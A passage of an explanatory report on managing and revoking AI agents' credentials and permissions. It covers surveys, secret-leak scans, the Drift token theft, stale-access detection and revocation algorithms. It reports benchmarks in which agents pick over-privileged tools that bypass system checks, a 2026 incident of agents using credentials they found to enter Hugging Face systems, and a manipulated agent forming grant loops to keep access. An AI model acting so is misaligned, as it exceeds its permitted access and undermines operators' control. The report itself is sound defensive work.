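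Task contracts are another source of error. When Santos-Grueiro deliberately put the wrong file in a contract's list of permitted extra access, PORTICO let the agent use that file. Eight templates covered the 70 test tasks, which suggests that developers needn't write every contract from scratch. However, the paper doesn't measure how long the contracts took to write or whether different people would write the same ones. Rashidi found that none of the enforcement mechanisms in a review of 39 papers dealt with mistakes by the person who writes the rules.

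*Beyond OAuth* presents an alternative system that derives permissions for each task from a description in ordinary language. In its tests, the system allowed every legitimate task and blocked every malicious call. But descriptions can be ambiguous, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a manipulated prompt could lead to broader permissions than the user intended. A person still needs to review the resulting permissions when the consequences are serious.

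### Calls that arrive together

Rules that depend on history or closure can fail when several agents act at once. Suppose R asks to read a contract just as V asks to send an email. If the checkpoint evaluates both requests before recording either, *H* is empty each time and both pass, although together they form a prohibited pair. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) calls this *stale authorization*, meaning a decision based on information that has changed by the time the action takes effect. Muruaga's proof excludes it by requiring the checkpoint to process requests one at a time, which could slow a large group of agents.

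Closure has a similar gap:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00:00.0 | PORTICO approves a write to `serialization.py` |
| 12:00:00.1 | The tests pass and the grant closes |
| 12:00:00.2 | The write reaches the file |

The agent had permission when PORTICO checked, but not when the file changed. Santos-Grueiro's experiments avoided the problem by handling one request at a time. For systems that handle several at once, the paper requires software either to put the write and the closing of the grant in a definite order, or to check the handle again immediately before the write. If the second check and the write are separate steps, the grant could still close between them, so the component that changes the file must do both in a single operation.

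## Whether organisations can keep a complete record

The operator could have stopped Monday's email if her record had listed the scheduler's copy of M. Supporters of the four views disagree about whether real organisations can keep such a complete record. Those who favour the record blame today's gaps on poor software and habits, which they think a company can fix. Supporters of the other three views expect that some access will always go unlisted, so they prefer controls that still work when the record is wrong.

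Most of the evidence comes from surveys in which security staff describe their own companies. GitGuardian, which searches for leaked credentials, has also tested how many still work. Two recent break-ins show what companies did in an emergency about credentials that still worked.

### Survey answers about machine credentials

News reports most often quote the finding that 92% of organisations fail to rotate their machine credentials, the ones that programs use, every 90 days. *Rotating* a credential means replacing it with a new one and disabling the old one. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, published the figure in March in its *2026 SANS State of Identity Threats & Defenses Survey Insights Event* (2026). More than 500 security professionals took part, 85% of them in the United States, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76%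 Increase in NHIs*.

The question was what share of these credentials an organisation rotates every 90 days. Only 8% answered more than three quarters. The other 92% includes the 59% who rotate fewer than half, which *SANS 2026 ITDR Report* (Greene, 2026) gives separately, and apparently also the 15% who don't know their rate. If those two groups don't overlap, about 18% rotate between half and three quarters. SANS describes the whole 92% as failing to rotate "the majority" of their credentials, which would be wrong for that 18%, so the 59% is the safer number to quote.

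Rotation is also only indirect evidence about records. A company can list a key, know its owner and still leave it unchanged for years. Infosecurity Magazine reports that companies avoid rotation because they fear breaking service accounts (accounts that programs use). This suggests many companies know a key exists but not everything that depends on it. The 15% who don't know their rate are more direct evidence of a poor record, as are the 5% who don't know whether their organisation runs AI agents.

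The SANS figures on rotation cover ordinary programs as well as agents. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit industry association, has asked specifically about agents in several surveys. Three are relevant to record-keeping: *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (CSA, 2026), *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) and *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (CSA, 2026). A different company paid for each survey.

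| Sponsor | Date of survey | Responses | Question, in short | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token Security | January 2026 | 418 | Have you discovered unknown agents in the past year? | 82% had, 41% more than once |
| Aembit | January 2026 | 228 | How often do you rotate agents' credentials? | 33% unsure, 9% rarely or never |
| Strata Identity | September–October 2025 | 285 | Do you keep a real-time inventory of active agents? | 21% do |

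The first answer in the Token Security survey shows that companies' records were incomplete before they discovered the unknown agents. A company can add an agent to its record the same day it discovers it, so the answer doesn't support the claim that the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) drew from it in the survey's press release, that 82% of enterprises *have* unknown agents.

In the same survey, 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents. If both percentages cover all the respondents, at least 50% (68 + 82 − 100) were highly confident and had found agents they hadn't known about. Their confidence may still be justified, because a company that searches hard will find more unknown agents than a company that never looks, and may trust its record more as a result. We therefore can't infer from the number of discoveries how many agents are still missing.

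The answers about retiring agents are more worrying. These companies seem to be much better at recording new agents than at making sure their access ends. While 59% said they clearly document what an agent is for and 68% review permissions, only 21% had a formal process for decommissioning agents, and 19% were highly confident that they retire them fully.

Shared accounts also make agents hard to track. In Baron's survey, 43% of organisations said an agent usually acts through a shared service account, and 31% said it acts under a person's identity. Only 36% gave agents identities of their own (respondents could choose several answers). If V and four other agents send mail from one shared account, even a perfect list of accounts won't show which agents can send mail.

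Some of Baron's numbers are less alarming than they look. The 68% of organisations reported as unable to clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's includes everyone who didn't choose "very clearly". The 33% who were unsure about credential rotation may include some of the 18% who reported no agents. And 37% said they replace agents' credentials at least weekly, roughly as supporters of expiry recommend, including 20% who do so continuously or at every use.

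### Who answers, and who pays

People can report only the agents they know about, and executives may overestimate how much they know. Help Net Security's *Identity security planning for 2026 is shifting under pressure* reports that ManageEngine, which sells IT management software, surveyed 515 identity and security leaders in the United States and Canada. About eight in ten executives believed their organisation comprehensively tracked dormant or orphaned machine identities, according to IT Brew's *Leaders overestimate their organizations’ handle on machine identities* (2026). Only 50% to 70% of middle managers and IT staff agreed. A survey with a larger share of executives would therefore make records look more complete.

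Sponsorship probably has the opposite effect. Token Security sells software that discovers agents, and Aembit sells software that manages their credentials, so both benefit if readers conclude that their own records are poor. Each company paid for its survey and helped write the questions, although CSA's analysts interpreted the answers. SANS also had sponsors, but Greene says they had no part in the design, data collection or analysis.

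Results can also vary a lot between surveys on the same subject. In the Token Security survey, 65% of respondents reported an incident involving an agent in the past year, compared with 47% in another survey by the Cloud Security Alliance. The difference could come from the wording or from who chose to answer, so it would be unwise to rely on any of these percentages to within ten points.

The surveys are more useful for showing the size of the job. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found an average of 109 machine identities for every human one, according to Help Net Security's *Machine identities outnumber humans 109 to 1* (2026). Most of the organisations surveyed could explain what their agents were for, but far fewer could define what the agents could access or when that access would end. At 109 to 1, a company with 1,000 employees has about 109,000 machine identities. If checking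 one takes five minutes, a full review takes about 9,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for five people. Many of the entries would be out of date by the time they finished, so software has to do most of the record-keeping.

### Keys that still work years later

A scan can test a credential directly, so its results don't depend on anyone's memory. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that the company's scan of public code on GitHub found 28.65 million new passwords, keys and other secrets in 2025, 34% more than the year before.

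GitGuardian also retested secrets it had found and confirmed as working in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026. Fewer than one in ten of the secrets thatworked in January 2025 therefore stopped working over the following year. Of the working secrets GitGuardian found in later years, 66% of those from 2023, 70% of those from 2024 and 77% of those from 2025 were still valid.

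These keys were all on public web pages, and GitGuardian emails many of the people who publish them. It sent 2.5 million such alerts in 2025, so some of the owners must have known about the leak and left the key working anyway. GitGuardian's explanation is that people copy a key into build systems, containers and several projects, and then can't replace it without breaking something. Adding such a key to an inventory wouldn't make it any easier to revoke.

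The 64% covers only keys that were published by accident and that GitGuardian can test. Companies that publish their keys by accident are probably less careful than average, and GitGuardian has no test for 46% of the critical secrets it finds. It also sells tools for finding and managing secrets, so it has the same commercial interest as the survey sponsors. But testing whether a key works leaves less room for interpretation than asking people how confident they are.

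GitGuardian also searched public configuration files for MCP servers, where some people store keys for agents' tools. In 2025 it found 24,008 different secrets in these files, of which 2,117 (8.8%) worked when it found them. The others may have been expired, fake or impossible to test. Some official setup guides tell users to put the key in the configuration file itself. If V's developer followed such a guide, M would be in a file in the project folder, and everyone who copied the folder would also get M.

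Many tool servers run on shared hosting platforms, which hold many customers' keys in one place. GitGuardian's researchers found a flaw in Smithery, a popular registry that hosts MCP servers, that could have let an outsider control more than 3,000 servers and obtain keys belonging to thousands of customers. A customer's own record might list the key and the server it was for, but it wouldn't show that a single token at the hosting company gave access to all of those servers.

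The most useful measurement for this dispute is the number of copies of each secret. GitGuardian analysed secrets that malware had collected in a recent attack and found 33,185 different ones on 6,943 machines. At least 3,760 still worked, and each of these appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as settings files and the caches of development tools. Most of the machines were automated build servers, and people who install infected software may not be typical, but the figure gives some idea of what a complete record would require. A company that listed every secret once would still not have recorded the eight or so places where a thief or an agent could find each one.

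### The Salesloft Drift theft

Sometimes another company holds the credential. Drift is an AI chat program for company websites, and its owner, Salesloft, lets customers connect it to services such as Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. To make the connection, Drift held OAuth tokens for each customer's account. In 2025, attackers got into Drift's cloud environment and took those tokens, as Salesloft explained in a statement that Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* quotes. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's report on the theft, give these dates:

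| August 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–18 | Attackers use the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
| 9 | Attackers use other Drift tokens to read email in a few Google accounts |
| 20 | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens |
| 28 | Google confirms the theft of the email tokens and reports that it has revoked them |

A Google analyst told CyberScoop that the theft had potentially affected more than 700 organisations. By September, 22 companies had confirmed that it affected them, according to The Hacker News (2025). The two numbers measure different things, since a company can be exposed without losing any data.

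A customer with a perfect inventory would have had an entry for Drift's access to its Salesforce account. The entry would have helped the customer disconnect Drift quickly, but it couldn't have shown that someone else had a copy of the token. Even on 20 August, when Salesloft sent an alert asking customers to reconnect Drift and Salesforce, it didn't mention that anyone had stolen the tokens, as Krebs on Security (2025) points out.

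Salesforce had issued the tokens, so it could revoke them all at once without anyone having to find the copies. For this kind of emergency, the service's list of issued credentials was enough. But several services had issued tokens to Drift. The first revocation ended access to Salesforce, and Google did not confirm the theft of the email tokens until eight days later. Larsen and colleagues then advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.

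The attackers also searched the exported records for other credentials, including keys for Amazon's cloud service. Revoking Drift's tokens did not affect these credentials. If someone at a customer had once pasted M into a support ticket, few inventories would have included that copy, and the customer would have needed to find the ticket or replace M as a precaution.

### The Hugging Face incident

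In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used working credentials they had found to get into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face revoked the affected credentials, replaced a broader set and advised users to replace their own tokens, according to Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers*. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials when OpenAI asked it to.

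### Two meanings of "complete"

Part of the disagreement is about what "complete" means. A list of every credential a service has issued looks achievable, because the service has to recognise a credential in order to accept it, though there are exceptions, such as self-contained tokens that the issuer doesn't keep on file. A list of everyone who holds a copy looks out of reach, given the eight places per machine and the tokens in Drift's cloud.

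GitGuardian's repeated tests are the strongest evidence for expiry. With an end date, keys from 2022 would have stopped working by 2026, even if their owners ignored a warning. Expiry would have helped less against the Drift thieves, who were active for ten days. Short-lived access tokens wouldn't have stopped them if they also had working refresh tokens.

The data on copies support using gateways that keep credentials away from agents and developers' machines. But Drift and Smithery also held credentials for others, and in both cases one weakness exposed many customers. None of this evidence comes from tests of capabilities. A narrower token would have limited what the Drift thieves could export, but a stolen copy would still have worked as well for them as for Drift.

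The surveys give the least support to the idea that organisations can keep a complete record, because many companies say they find unknown agents and few say they retire agents properly. But the surveys describe how companies behave now, often with agents they have only just started using, so they can't show that a company would fail if it made a serious effort.

### An audit that could settle the dispute

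To check whether a company's record is complete, an auditor would have to compare the access it has registered with the access that a separate search finds. The closest published figures are from Orchid Security, which sells identity software. *Agent AI is Coming. Are You Ready?* (2026), an article Orchid contributed to The Hacker News, reports that two thirds of non-human accounts exist only inside individual applications, where the central identity team can't see them, and that 40% of all accounts remained after their authorised user was gone. These are the right things to count, but the article doesn't give the number of companies or explain how Orchid counted the accounts, and the figures aren't specific to agents.

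A better audit would use companies chosen at random and searchers who hadn't seen the record. Suppose the record contains *n*₁ live credentials, the search finds *n*₂, and *m* appear in both. Then

estimated coverage of the record = *m* / *n*₂,

estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

An organisation can estimate how many live credentials are missing from its record by comparing the record with the results of a separate search. If the record has 800 live credentials, the search finds 600, and 480 are in both, the record covers about 80% of the total (480 of the 600 found), so the total is about 1,000. The two lists together contain 920, so about 80 credentials are in neither. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by catching and marking some, then counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

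The method assumes that the search is as likely to find an unregistered credential as a registered one. But an unregistered key is probably harder to find, so the true number of hidden credentials would be higher than 80. The auditor could check this by planting harmless test keys in places such as old scheduled jobs and counting how many the search finds.

The auditor would also have to check whether the work each live credential was issued for had ended. If a company's record covered nearly everything but a third of the registered credentials were stale, improving the record wouldn't help much, and the company should add end dates to credentials. If coverage stayed near 80% after a year of serious effort to improve it, the company would need controls that also work on access missing from the record. Coverage close to 100%, with few stale credentials, would be strong evidence for the first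 view.

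## How access that is no longer needed is found

An auditor who has found every live credential still has to decide which ones to remove. Two weeks after the contract job, D still opens the document store, and nothing in the token shows whether anyone still needs that access.

People disagree about what counts as evidence that access is stale. It could be that nobody has used the access lately, that its owner has left, that the task it was for has closed, or that nobody can give a good reason to keep it. These signs can point to quite different access, as in four hypothetical cases:

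| Access | Still needed? | Unused for 90 days | No current owner | Task closed | No good reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, two weeks after the contract job | No | | | Yes | Yes |
| The scheduler's copy of M, used every Monday | No | | | Yes | Yes |
| A key for filing the annual accounts | Yes | Yes | | | |
| A payroll agent's key, after its owner resigned | Yes | | Yes | | |

In this case, checking for access that is unused or has no owner finds only access that someone still needs. Checking for closed tasks and missing reasons finds the two credentials that are no longer needed, but these checks work only if someone recorded the task or the reason.

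### Comparing grants with last use

Cloud providers' tools look for disuse. The principle is to subtract what an agent uses from what it can reach:

candidates for removal = reach − observed use,

where observed use covers a fixed period, such as the last 90 days. R can reach D, V and, through V, M. If R has read documents in that time but never called V, the candidates are V and M. The operator should then remove R's permission to call V. Revoking M would also stop V from sending mail for anyone else.

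The cloud service AWS has a tool that does this for its own accounts. According to AWS's *Create an IAM Access Analyzer unused access analyzer* and AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings*, it works as follows:

1. The operator chooses a period of 1 to 365 days. The default is 90.
2. The tool skips any permission that is newer than this.
3. It looks up when someone last used each remaining role, key, password and permission.
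4. It reports those with no use in the period, except for accounts that the operator has tagged as exceptions.

Google's version, described in Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations*, compares an account's permissions with those the account used in the last 90 days, then keeps any unused ones that a machine-learning model predicts it will need later. If people who use permissions A and B usually use C as well, the model may keep C for someone who has used only A and B. The tool then suggests a smaller role or none at all, and a person decides whether to apply the change. Google Cloud warns that a suggestion may still remove access that someone needs.

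Both tools mainly examine permissions, which are only part of an agent's reach. AWS's tool reads the policies attached to a role, so it would miss R's ability to send mail through V. Google's tool also reports accounts that can impersonate an account in another project, which covers some indirect access.

### What a 90-day rule catches

Suppose a company has 200 grants, of which 60 are unneeded. A 90-day rule flags 55 grants, including 45 of the unneeded ones and 10 that someone needs but rarely uses. Its *precision*, the share of flagged grants that really are unneeded, is 45/55, or 82%. Its *recall*, the share of unneeded grants that it flags, is 45/60, or 75%. With other periods, the results might look like this (all the numbers are invented):

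| Period without use | Unneeded grants flagged | Needed grants flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 54 | 30 | 64% | 90% |
| 90 days | 45 | 10 | 82% | 75% |
| 365 days | 24 | 1 | 96% | 40% |

Requiring a longer period of disuse before flagging a grant can't add grants to the list, because any grant unused for 365 days has also been unused for 90. Recall therefore falls or stays the same. Precision usually rises, because the first grants to drop off the list tend to be ones that people still use occasionally. A longer period also delays flagging. If a grant was last used on Friday, even a 90-day rule can't flag it for about three months.

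A real company doesn't know that it has 60 unneeded grants. It can estimate precision by asking the owners of the flagged grants whether they still need them, but to estimate recall it also has to check a random sample of the unflagged grants. In the example, 15 of the 145 unflagged grants, about one in ten, are unneeded.

Yearly jobs cause some of the false alarms. Even the longest period AWS allows isn't always enough, because a job that runs on the last Friday of each year sometimes goes 371 days between runs. AWS keeps data on the use of each service for at least 400 days, so an operator can look further back before removing anything. She could also tag the job's account as an exception, but the tag would keep hiding the account after the company drops the job. It's safer to disable a flagged key for a while before deleting it, so she can restore it if something breaks.

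The usage data can also make access look needed when it isn't. AWS counts refused requests when it reports the last use of a service. When a program checks which permissions on a list it has, Google's platform counts every permission on the list as used. If an agent ran this check each morning, none of the permissions it checked would ever show up as unused.

### Agents that use access they don't need

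A last-use rule will never flag M, because the scheduler uses it every Monday even though nobody wants the weekly update any more. An agent can cause the same problem by choosing a more powerful tool than its work requires. Two benchmarks from 2026 test how often this happens.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduced ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks in areas such as databases and healthcare. For each task the agent gets six tools, three narrow and three broad. To change an employee's manager, for example, it can go through the normal personnel system or write directly to the database, which bypasses the system's checks. Two language models and then human reviewers confirmed that any of the six tools could complete the task. The narrow tools return temporary errors at first, and the agent has five turns. It fails the test if it uses a broad tool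 before trying all three narrow ones.

Six of the eleven models tested on ToolPrivBench failed more than 30% of the time. The small model Qwen3-8B failed 64.9% of the time, while GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. GPT-5.2 chose broad tools much more often after errors. It chose one immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Safety training didn't reliably help. After training to refuse harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B scored much better on a test of harmful behaviour, but its failure rate on ToolPrivBench rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

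In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) repeated the 544 tasks with eight models and labelled each tool with how powerful it was. The labels cut the failure rate of Qwen3.5-397B from 38.4% to 19.1%. However, the model often tried each narrow tool only once before turning to a broad one, although a second try would have worked. The share of tasks it completed without any broad tool rose only from 18.8% to 21.5%. Adding an instruction to use the least powerful tool that would work raised that share to 51.1%.

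ToolPrivBench also tested three models without the errors. Two of them, both from the Qwen3 family, used a broad tool in only 8.1% and 6.1% of tasks. Its main results are therefore better evidence of how agents react to errors than of how often they use too much access in ordinary work.

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around *skills*, which are written instructions that tell an agent how to do a kind of task and what limits apply. It covers email, online shopping and files, with 20 skills for each. In one part, ten models each received 600 requests and had to pick the least powerful skill sufficient for the task. They failed on 35.5% to 52.7% of requests. Failure rates were 3.3% to 16.7% when the request made the required access fairly explicit, and 75.3% to 87.3% when it suggested a wider scope than necessary.

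In the other part, the models received a skill with its full instructions and had to choose tools for 1,543 requests. The failure rate was 45.2% to 66.6%, but this includes cases in which a model gave no usable answer. The models chose tools beyond the correct set in 43.8% to 61.2% of cases. That range may still overstate excess access, because FORTIS counts any tool outside the reference set as excess, even one that only reads. The models also chose tools from a list without running them, so they couldn't correct a first mistake.

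Both benchmarks give good reason to doubt that an agent needs a tool just because it uses it often. If an agent tries the personnel system, gets an error and then writes to the database, the logs record both tools as used, and a last-use rule flags neither. If the agent always writes directly to the database, the rule flags the personnel system, and an operator who follows the rule removes the safer tool.

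### Looking for a missing owner

A program looks up each agent's recorded owner in the staff directory. If the owner has left, the program sends their manager a request to name a new one. If nobody agrees to own the agent, an operator disables it.

The lookup has to check whether the responsible person's account is enabled, as well as whether it exists. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, a system for managing agents' identities, requires each agent to have at least one *sponsor*, a person responsible for it. Semperis, a security company, points out that the system's overview page counts an agent as unmanaged if its sponsor's account has been deleted, but not if the account is only disabled. An agent can therefore still appear managed after its sponsor has left the organization.

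Microsoft also offers workflow templates that transfer an agent to someone else when its sponsor leaves or changes roles. Guides disagree about whether the transfer happens by default. *Control 2.26*, a guide to managing agents in Entra, describes a transfer to the sponsor's manager as built in. Simform, a software company, says that an administrator has to set it up and that it works only if the directory lists the sponsor's manager. In Simform's example, a finance manager builds an agent in March and leaves in September. Her own manager left in June and her manager field is blank, so the agent keeps running in her name. Microsoft's description of the templates fits Simform's account better. An operator can check what happens at her own company by disabling a dummy sponsor's account.

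A missing owner is weak evidence that access is no longer needed. A payroll agent, for example, still has to pay people after its owner resigns. It's better to treat the missing owner as a separate, urgent problem, because nobody is left to answer questions about the access. Transferring ownership automatically can hide this problem, since a manager who inherits forty agents is listed as their owner but may not know what any of them does.

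### Closed tasks and failed justifications

A finished task is much more direct evidence, and a program can detect it quickly:

1. When an agent receives access, the issuer records the task's identifier with the grant.
2. When someone closes the task, the program finds every live grant with that identifier.
3. It flags a grant if all the tasks recorded for it have closed.

D would appear on the list on Friday evening, without a 90-day wait. PORTICO goes further and ends the access instead of only listing it. The program needs a separate rule for grants with no recorded task. Otherwise it might flag all of them, since an empty task list contains no open tasks. If nobody closes the contract job for a year, D will look needed that whole time.

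Some access, such as the payroll agent's, has no natural end, but an operator can check whether the reason for it still holds. Roy Katmor, head of Orchid Security, suggests in Help Net Security's *A five-part inventory for your AI agent credentials* comparing what the company approved with what the agent does. If the approved purpose is "change reporting lines through the personnel system", direct writes to the database fall outside it, even if the agent makes them often. A purpose as broad as "HR support" would cover nearly anything, so the comparison would reveal little.

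Companies also differ over what should happen when nobody answers. Google's tool leaves access in place until a person applies its suggestion. *Control 2.26* requires a person to approve each renewal and document a business reason, so access ends if nobody responds. That removes more stale access, but payroll could stop because an owner missed an email. Ending access by default makes sense for customer records or payments, while a key that only reads public files can stay active until someone answers.

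According to SC Media, Saviynt, which sells identity software, thinks owners should be able to review an agent's access at any time instead of waiting for a quarterly review. Developers often give an agent broad access for its first tests, and nobody remembers to narrow it. An on-demand review lets the owner remove a tool as soon as testing ends, which leaves much less time for something to go wrong.

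### When several agents share a token

Last-use analysis needs to know which agent made each request. Suppose V, a billing agent and a newsletter agent all use M. The mail service's log shows only their combined activity:

use(M) = use(V) ∪ use(billing) ∪ use(newsletter).

If the log shows that M was used today to send mail and read the inbox, the operator can't tell whether V did either. After V retires, she can't narrow M's permissions to what the other two agents need, because she doesn't know what they need. Revoking M would cut them both off. Help Net Security describes this kind of token as one that causes trouble when an agent retires.

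The solution is to give each agent its own identity and its own credentials. Microsoft says that agents built on its platforms can get an identity automatically, and compares this to stamping a vehicle number on each car as it leaves the factory. For a key that several agents already share, the operator has to separate them:

1. She creates a new key for each agent that she knows uses M.
2. She switches the agents to their new keys one at a time.
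3. She watches the log for further use of M.
4. She revokes M once she has dealt with any requests she can't explain.

The third step can also reveal unrecorded copies such as the scheduler's, because the scheduler's requests are no longer mixed in with those of the three agents. If she suspects that someone has stolen M, she should revoke it immediately and accept the disruption.

### Testing after shutdown

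An operator who has revoked a credential can try to use it. This is a direct way to check whether it still works, and it avoids relying on a success message from the server, which may be wrong. The test needs some care:

1. Before the shutdown, she chooses a harmless operation for each credential, such as reading a test file, and confirms that it works.
2. She revokes the credential and waits for the revocation to spread.
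3. She repeats the operation. For a refresh token, she tries to get a new access token.
4. She checks why the attempt failed, then destroys her copy of the credential.

Without the first step, a failure might only mean that she had copied the key incorrectly. The reason for the failure matters in the last step because a network fault can also cause one. If D is self-contained, she may have to wait until it expires before the store refuses it.

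Deleting the place where a key is stored doesn't disable the key. NHI Mgmt Group cites a 2023 study that found 3,938 different secrets in published Python packages, 768 of which still worked. The group also notes that withdrawing a package doesn't remove the secrets in it.

Testing one credential can't show that the agent has no other means of access. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which revoking the same grant ends an agent's access in one case but not in another, where a second grant still allows it. The operator should test whether the agent can still do the operation with any credential or through any other agent it could call.

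### Retiring one agent

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security risks, ranked improper offboarding first among the risks to non-human identities in 2025. Astrix's *OWASP NHI Top 10* defines it as failing to deactivate identities such as service accounts and access keys once nobody needs them. *OWASP Non-Human Identities Top 10 ja*, the unofficial Japanese translation, lists using one identity for several purposes ninth. The list covers ordinary programs as well as agents, so it doesn't measure how often companies fail to retire agents properly.

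Suppose the company wants to retire V. The operator could proceed as follows, using steps that Help Net Security and SC Media recommend:

1. She finds out who depends on V. A backward search through the record of grants gives P, R and the user.
2. She blocks new calls to V, so that no more work arrives.
3. She looks for work V has left behind, such as the weekly update or a task it passed to another agent, and sorts it by whether anyone can undo it. A draft email is easy to delete, but a payment already in process is not.
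4. She saves the evidence for V's past decisions and decides what to do with its stored data.
5. She separates any shared credentials, revokes V's own, and removes its grants and connections.
6. She tests whether anything still works.
7. She records who approved the retirement and what access she removed.

A company has to save the evidence behind an agent's decisions before it deletes anything. Help Net Security gives the example of an agent that helped decide loan applications for 18 months. Two years after a newer model replaced it, a rejected customer's lawyer asks for the reasons. The company would need the model and prompt version from the day of the decision, along with the data the agent saw, the tools it called and the policy in force. A copy of the agent's final settings wouldn't be enough, because they may have changed after the decision. The agent's stored data may also include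 customer information, some of which the company has to keep and some of which it should delete.

Deleting the agent's identity may leave other things to clean up. Microsoft explains that in Entra, any user accounts that belonged to the agent remain. They can't sign in, but they don't appear as disabled, and an administrator has to delete them by hand.

Help Net Security also recommends recording when the company disabled the agent's identity and when anything last acted under it. For V, the record might show Friday at 18:00 and the following Monday at 09:00. In that case, something is still using V's access, and the operator has to find the scheduler. She can find the time of the last action by checking when each credential was last used. AWS's *How do I identify when an IAM access key was last used?* explains how to do this for AWS keys. She should also note when she ran her own tests,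 since they may appear in the same data.

On the day V retires, she can't be sure of the second time. A forgotten weekly job will show up within a week, but a yearly one could take a year, so she should leave an alert on V's identity and old keys for at least a year.

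## Who loses access when a grant is revoked, and what loops change

After revoking a grant that nobody needs, the operator has to work out which agents lose access. This is easy when every agent has one grantor, but agents often have several, and some agents grant access to each other.

Suppose each grant between agents in the contract job also passes on permission to work on the contracts. An agent then has that permission as long as a chain of live grants leads from the user to it. The grants are user → P, P → R, P → V, R → V and V → R.

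| Revoked | Who should lose access | Grants R still has | Grants V still has |
|---|---|---|---|
| P → R | Nobody, since V still supports R | V → R | P → V, R → V |
| P → V | Nobody, since R still supports V | P → R, V → R | R → V |
| Both | R and V | V → R | R → V |

In the last row, each agent still has one grant, so a program that removes only agents with no grants would remove neither, even though no chain connects them to the user any more.

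### Counting grants or tracing them

Software that manages memory has the same problem when it decides which stored objects to delete. *Reference counting* counts the references to each object and deletes the object when the count reaches zero. If two objects refer to each other, their counts never reach zero, so they stay in memory even when the rest of the program can't reach them. *Tracing* starts from the variables in use, follows every reference, and deletes whatever it doesn't reach.

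Tracing access uses the graph search described earlier, starting from the user. After the operator revokes both of P's grants, the search finds only P, so R and V lose access.

Counting starts with every agent having access, then removes agents that have no support. Each agent in a loop is supported by another, so counting removes none of them. Tracing instead starts with only the root having access, then adds the agents the root supports.

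Counting can still work if the program treats the loop as one group and counts only the grants that come from outside it. R and V have two such grants, and the count falls to zero when the operator revokes both. But the program has to work out the groups again whenever a grant inside a loop changes, so it's simpler to search from the user each time.

A manipulated agent could also create a loop on purpose. If R is about to lose P's grant, it can authorise V and get V to authorise R in return. R would then keep its access on a platform that counts grants.

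### Timestamps in System R

Griffiths and Wade (1976), in *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System*, dealt with loops in System R, an early IBM database. A table's creator could give other users a privilege, such as reading the table, and let them pass it on. Griffiths and Wade wanted each revocation to leave the record as if the revoked grant had never existed. They considered stopping a revocation at any user who had another grant of the same privilege, but rejected this because the other grant might be part of a loop.

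Their solution gives each grant a number that increases with time. When someone revokes a grant to R, the algorithm:

1. deletes that grant;
2. finds the oldest grant of the same privilege that R still has;
3. revokes every grant R made before that one, or all of them if R has none left, and repeats the procedure for each recipient.

Suppose the contract job's grants have the numbers 10 for user → P, 20 for P → R, 30 for P → V, 40 for R → V and 50 for V → R. The operator revokes P → R, then P → V:

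| Deleted grant | What the algorithm finds next |
|---|---|
| P → R (20) | R's oldest remaining grant is from 50. R authorised V at 40, so R → V must go. |
| R → V (40) | V still has a grant from 30. V authorised R at 50, so V → R stays. |
| P → V (30) | V has no grants left, so V → R must go. |
| V → R (50) | R has no grants left and has made no others. |

A loop can't survive because each remaining grant depends on an earlier one. Earlier grants have smaller numbers, so a chain followed backwards can't return to its starting point and has to end at the creator.

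The algorithm deletes R → V after the first revocation, although R still has access through V. This follows from the rule, because if P had never authorised R, R would have had nothing to pass on at 40. If P later authorises R again and then revokes P → V, V loses access, but it would still have access through R if the system had kept R → V.

In 1978, Ronald Fagin showed that the original System R mechanism could deny users a privilege they should have. When someone repeated a grant, System R kept only the earlier timestamp. Suppose the user authorises P at time 10, and P authorises V at 20. A second user, Bob, authorises P at 30, and P repeats its grant to V at 40. If the first user now revokes her grant, the oldest grant P still holds is from 30, so the algorithm deletes P's grant to V from 20. V loses access, although P authorised it again after receiving Bob's grant. Fagin corrected this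 by storing repeated grants separately, and he proved that the modified mechanism works correctly. An agent platform that uses timestamps should do the same, even if merging repeated grants would save space.

Griffiths and Wade also noticed that the first user can't see Bob's grant, so she can't predict whether V will keep its access when she revokes her own grant. They proposed letting users label grants. If she labels her grant to P "contracts" and P uses the same label when it authorises V, revoking her grant also revokes P's grant to V, even if Bob has given P the same privilege without that label. P's grant to V survives only if P has another grant labelled "contracts" from an independent source.

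Griffiths and Wade compare this to capabilities, where each copy derives from exactly one other. Labels would suit agents because a platform can use the task's identifier as the label. When the task closes, its grants end without affecting the work P does for Bob.

### Forbidding loops

Purdue University's lecture slides *The Griffith-Wade Scheme* describe the grant and revoke mechanism as essentially unchanged in later databases. But PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, tries to prevent loops instead of dealing with them during revocation. Lane explains why in *Re: Bogus permissions display in 7.4*, a message to PostgreSQL's developers. If A authorises B, B authorises C, and C authorises B, A can no longer revoke B's access, because the software finds that B still has a grant from C.

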